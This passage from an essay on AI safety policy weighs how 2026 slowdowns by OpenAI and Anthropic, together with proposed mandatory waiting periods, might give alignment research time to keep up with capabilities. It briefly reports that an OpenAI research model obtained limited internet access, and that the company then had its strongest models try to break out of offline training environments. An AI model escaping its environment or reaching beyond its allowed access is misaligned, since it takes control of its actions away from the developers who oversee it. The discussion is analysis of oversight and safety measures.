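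AI assistance speeds up both, though perhaps not equally. In an informal poll in late 2025, Leike's fellow alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI tools. This suggests they thought the tools raised each remaining person's output by at least 11–33%. The figure has probably risen a lot since, but most of the work Claude had taken over was engineering, which is the easily checked part of the job.

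Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on alignment takes longer to arrive. Their agents could make about 150 attempts in two days because each attempt needed only half an hour of training. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days. If every attempt took two days to assess, five agents in parallel would need 60 days for the same 150 attempts. With time horizons doubling every four months, the length of the tasks models could complete would grow by about 40% in that time.

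The gap may be avoidable. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which experiments will work, so that researchers run fewer slow ones. Greenblatt's remark about effort also implies that more people and computing power would help.

### What the pauses bought

Slower capabilities research would give the replacements more time. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026.

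OpenAI's pause that month came after a research model got limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company responded by building offline training environments and having its strongest models try to break out of them. This was sensible and may prevent another escape, but it doesn't help anyone tell good research from bad.

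Anthropic's delay is more relevant. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of its alignment. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are to follow.

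If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks. If the whole six-week delay carried through to later models, the longest tasks they could complete on a given date would be about a fifth shorter, and human checking would reach any given limit six weeks later. The real effect is probably smaller, because the delay applies to initial training, while smaller-scale research continues and developers can keep improving existing models with reinforcement learning. The transferred staff may matter more than the delay, since they could keep working on alignment after January.

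Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because only the company knows the original date and decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with new versions of Claude in September and November. The article concedes that something was probably delayed, since Anthropic had mentioned a delay of over a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would have legal consequences.

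Another rule Anthropic has adopted could help alignment research more directly. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model to make future models more capable, though it may use it for alignment and security. That is enough time for seven 48-hour searches like those in the August study, run one after another, and many more in parallel. A two-week head start with the new model is useful for fixing faults that have good benchmarks, but much too short for faults that take days to appear or for finding out whether a new oversight method works. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

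Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may be, with developers proving their safeguards before each new level. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, the first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. Companies that followed such a rule strictly would have to stop at about the point where Leike's "easy mode" ends and wait for better methods. The proposal doesn't cover what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

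So far, no one is required to wait for the replacements to be ready. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. It also relays a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. If they are right, developers' own evaluators already have to judge models much more capable than those the public can test.

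These delays are short compared with estimates of how much time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for many years of slowdown, because he and his colleagues don't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. Leike's target is nearer and might take far less time to reach. But his team spent months on hard-to-check tasks in 2025 and made little progress, so it would be surprising if another six weeks were enough.
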